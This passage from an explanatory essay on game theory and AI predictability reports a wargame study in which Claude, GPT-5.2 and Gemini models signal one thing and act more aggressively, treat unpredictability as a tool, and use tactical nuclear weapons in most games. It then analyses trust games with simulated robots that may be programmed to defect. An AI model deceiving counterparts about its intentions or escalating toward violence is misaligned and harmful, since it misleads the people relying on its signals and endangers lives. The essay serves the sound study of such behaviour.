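The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only a verbal description of each one. Both sides acted at the same time. Whichever side escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that escalated it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

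The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves, except in its last two columns.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Actions that matched the signal | Turns in which the model treated unpredictability as a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72–75% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 72–75% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% | 29% |

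Gemini came closest to following the madman theory. In one game it called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait." Opponents rated its signals "not credible" 21 per cent of the time, compared with 8 or 9 per cent for the other two models, and it won the fewest games. But the prompt described one of the two fictional leaders as unpredictable, so the idea didn't come from the models alone. Each model played only twelve games against other models, so luck could also explain much of the difference in wins.

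Claude's deception was more selective. Its low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but most of its higher-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see this pattern in the record but didn't adapt to it.

GPT-5.2 was predictable in games without a deadline. It signalled restraint and acted with restraint, so opponents learned that they could safely push it further. With a deadline approaching, it became far more aggressive. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched nuclear strikes in turn 19. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said. The long record of restraint misled Gemini because it came from turns in which GPT-5.2 could still wait.

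Nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the actual use of nuclear weapons. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or surrender.

All-out nuclear war was much less common. Models reached that level three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule raised less extreme nuclear actions by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. Schelling's threat depends on this kind of risk of accidental escalation, but the risk didn't deter the other side.

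The rules may explain why, since escalating further brought territory and the game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. Nuclear fighting destroyed forces on both sides, but a player who was about to lose anyway had little left to protect. In Schelling's terms, *L* was small compared with *G*, so even a high risk might not deter a losing side. The results are therefore better evidence of how these models play a game that rewards escalation than of how a model would advise a government in a real crisis. Payne also cautions that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with confidence and that newer models may behave differently.

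In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) describes a smaller set of exercises in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini reacted to one another's moves. Even models that recognised the risk of escalation could get drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, but Payne observed a similar case in which Claude, playing against itself, wrote that both sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral and then escalated sharply in the same turn.

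### When foreseeing an action helps both sides

Being readable can also let rivals make a deal that neither would otherwise risk. Kovařík and colleagues show this with a trust game, in which Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000 for an investment that will earn a $40,000 profit. If she trusts it, the robot can cooperate and split the profit, or defect and steal her money. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

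| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't examine the robot, Bob does better to send one that defects. She knows this and walks out, so both get nothing.

Suppose she can pay $2,000 for pure-strategy simulation, which shows her what the robot will do. She can then trust a robot that will cooperate and walk out on one that will defect. But if Bob always sent a cooperative robot, she would save the $2,000 and trust it without simulating it, which would tempt him to send one that defects.

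In equilibrium, each side therefore randomises. If the robot cooperates with probability *p*, Alice expects, in thousands of dollars, 120*p* − 100 from trusting it blindly and 20*p* − 2 from examining it first. These are equal at *p* = 0.98. Bob expects 20 from a cooperative robot, and 100 from a defecting one if Alice doesn't check it, so he is indifferent between the two when she trusts blindly one time in five. Alice then earns an average of $17,600 and Bob $20,000, whereas both earned nothing before.

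In an earlier paper, Kovařík and others proved that pure-strategy simulation brings a similar benefit in every "generalised trust game", a game where both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if Bob could commit to a definite action. The old equilibrium also still exists in the trust game. If Alice expects every robot to defect, she has no reason to pay for an examination, and Bob has no reason to send a better robot.

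### Why learning only the odds may not help

Suppose instead that the robot has a hidden source of randomness and Alice can learn only its probabilities, which is mixed-strategy simulation. Bob now has a reason to make the robot slightly dishonest. If it cooperates 99 per cent of the time, Alice will still trust it after examining it, because she expects to make money. He can keep lowering the rate until trusting the robot is worth nothing to her:

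$$20p - 100(1-p) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{100}{120} \approx 83.3\%$$

At that rate, Bob would earn an average of $33,300 from each loan. At 85 per cent, Alice would just recover the $2,000 she paid for the examination. But she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust the robot, so Bob doesn't need to let her recover it.

Alice can foresee that any robot Bob wants to send will leave her with a loss after she pays for the examination, so she doesn't examine it. She is then back in the original game, where her only sensible choice is to walk out.

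A hidden random choice saved Bob a penny a round in matching pennies, but here it costs him $20,000, because Alice would have trusted him if she could have predicted the choice. He would do better to use a robot that can't randomise, or to give Alice the seed and a way to check that the robot uses it.

### How partial trust restores the benefit

Learning the odds becomes useful again if Alice can choose how much to trust the robot. In an extended version of the game, she can secretly register the business in a place with higher taxes but safer banks. This reduces both the profit and the amount the robot can steal. The table again lists Alice's result first.

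| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

The robot can't tell whether Alice has trusted it fully or partially. She gets the same average result from both when

$$20p - 100(1-p) \;=\; 10p - 25(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{75}{85} \approx 88.2\%$$

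If Bob lowers the robot's rate of cooperation below 88.2 per cent, Alice will switch to partial trust after examining it, and his average result will fall from $29,400 to about $11,800. He therefore stops at that rate, where full trust is worth about $5,900 to Alice, more than the examination costs. (The paper rounds slightly differently, and gives 88.3 per cent here and 83.5 per cent for the first game.)

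Bob still sometimes sends a robot that always defects, since Alice doesn't always check. If an examination costs *c* thousand dollars, the payoffs imply that he does this with probability *c*/25, which is 8 per cent when an examination costs $2,000. Alice examines the robot about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts it partially. The table compares the equilibria when each examination costs $2,000.

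| What Alice can do | Alice's average result | Bob's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or walk out, without examining the robot | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the robot's exact action | $17,600 | $20,000 |
| Learn only its odds | 0 | 0 |
| Learn only its odds, and trust partially | $3,400 | $17,200 |

Alice benefits from having the partial option even though she never chooses it after an examination in this equilibrium. She could choose it if the robot's odds got worse, which gives Bob a reason to keep the odds good.

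Mixed-strategy simulation helps Alice only because the robot can't see her choice. If it could, Bob would program it to cooperate 83.3 per cent of the time under full trust and to always defect under partial trust. Alice would then have no good alternative to full trust, which would again be worth nothing to her. Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation can't help in any game where the simulated agent sees the other player's move before acting.

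They also identify three situations in which it does help:

- Alice can vary how much she trusts the robot, as in the example above, and some further conditions hold.
- The players need to coordinate their choices as well as trust each other.
- The simulated agent needs some privacy in order to cooperate.

In the third case, learning the odds can be better for both players than learning the exact action. For example, Bob might be willing to prove that his robot is honest but not to reveal the password it will choose for his bank account. An examination that predicted every random draw would reveal the password too.

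Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether mixed-strategy simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, so no known method can decide this quickly for every game.

### Committing to known odds

The trust game with mixed-strategy simulation resembles the Stackelberg games used for airport patrols, except that Alice, the follower, has to give up some of her payoff to see what Bob has committed to. If a leader can show its odds of taking each action without either player giving anything up, committing to those odds can bring a gain that committing to any single action could not.

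One of Schelling's examples fits a dispute over fishing. Bob decides whether to poach in Alice's waters, and Alice then chooses whether to spend the day fishing or patrolling. Alice's payoff comes first in the table.

| | Bob stays out | Bob poaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice fishes** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Alice patrols** | 0, 0 | −1, −3 |

If Alice makes no commitment, she will fish no matter what Bob does, so he poaches and she gets 0. If she commits to patrolling every day, he stays out, but she has no time to fish and still gets 0. Suppose she commits to patrolling with probability *x*, regardless of what he does. Poaching is then worth (1 − *x*) − 3*x* to Bob, which is negative when *x* is above 1/4. If she patrols 26 per cent of the time, he stays out and she earns an average of 0.74.

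As with the airport patrols, Bob may know the odds but not the schedule, or he would poach on the days when she fishes.

A leader who can commit to any odds over her actions can usually do at least as well as in an equilibrium where both players move at once. She can announce the odds she would have used in that equilibrium, adjusting them slightly if the follower would otherwise be indifferent between several replies. Committing to a definite action has no such guarantee, since in matching pennies it lets the follower win every time.

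The commitment also has to be believable, which can require evidence that helps the other side. Schelling notes that a country may have to demonstrate a weapon to prove it has one, and doing so may help the enemy prepare a defence. Alice would face the same problem if she could prove her patrol odds only by publishing the program and seed that produce her schedule.

### When the better predictor gets less

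A player may even gain from being predictable when the other player is a perfect predictor. The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an example from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who credit it to Vladimir Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing.

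A human plays against an AI agent that can simulate him perfectly and follows updateless decision theory, a proposed theory of how such agents should choose. The human can't simulate the agent, but he expects it to foresee whatever number he writes and make the best reply, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

The human wins $9 and the much better predictor wins $1. This seems to show that an agent can do worse by becoming better at prediction. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for this to happen. In a smaller version, each player writes 1 or 2 and wins that amount, but both get nothing if the total is more than 3. Suppose the agent predicts correctly with probability *p*, writes 1 if it expects a 2, and writes 2 if it expects a 1. Writing 2 earns the human 2*p* on average and writing 1 always earns 1, so the human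 does better by writing 2 whenever *p* is greater than ½.

Several readers of the post objected that this is just ordinary commitment. If the human wrote 9, showed it to the agent and left the room, the agent would also write 1, and explaining why wouldn't require a perfect predictor. The game resembles Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A rock on a car's accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken if the driver could see the rock. Another reader replied that a rock wants nothing and so can't really win, but that a human driver with slow reactions or bad judgement could have the same advantage.

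On this view, the human gains because he fixes his choice before the agent replies, and the agent's ability to predict him has the same effect as showing it the number. This seems right, but the advantage depends on the agent's skill at prediction. If the agent couldn't predict him, the human would have no reason to expect it to reply with 1, and writing 9 would probably leave him with nothing.

A second objection is that the human also predicts, since he correctly works out that the agent will write 1. He relies on one general fact, that the agent foresees his choice and makes the best reply, whereas the agent predicts him by simulating his reasoning in detail. So the example doesn't really show a player who can't predict beating one who can. One reader asked whether 9 would still be the best choice if the agent replied at random.

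If the agent could make itself always write 9, and the human knew this before choosing, he would do best to write 1. But if both players committed themselves to 9, both would get nothing. Nine and 1, 5 and 5, and 1 and 9 are all equilibria of this game. Which one the players reach depends on whose commitment the other player takes as fixed, not on the ability to predict alone.

The agent could also commit to known odds. Suppose it announces that it will write 5 if it foresees a 5. If it foresees a higher number, it will write 5 half the time and the number that brings the total to 10 the other half. Writing 9 then earns the human $4.50 on average, while writing 5 earns him $5, so he should write 5. If he writes 9 anyway, the agent still gets 50 cents on average, whereas it would get nothing if it always wrote 5. This is a small version of Schelling's threat, and it works only if the human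 learns the odds before he chooses and believes them.
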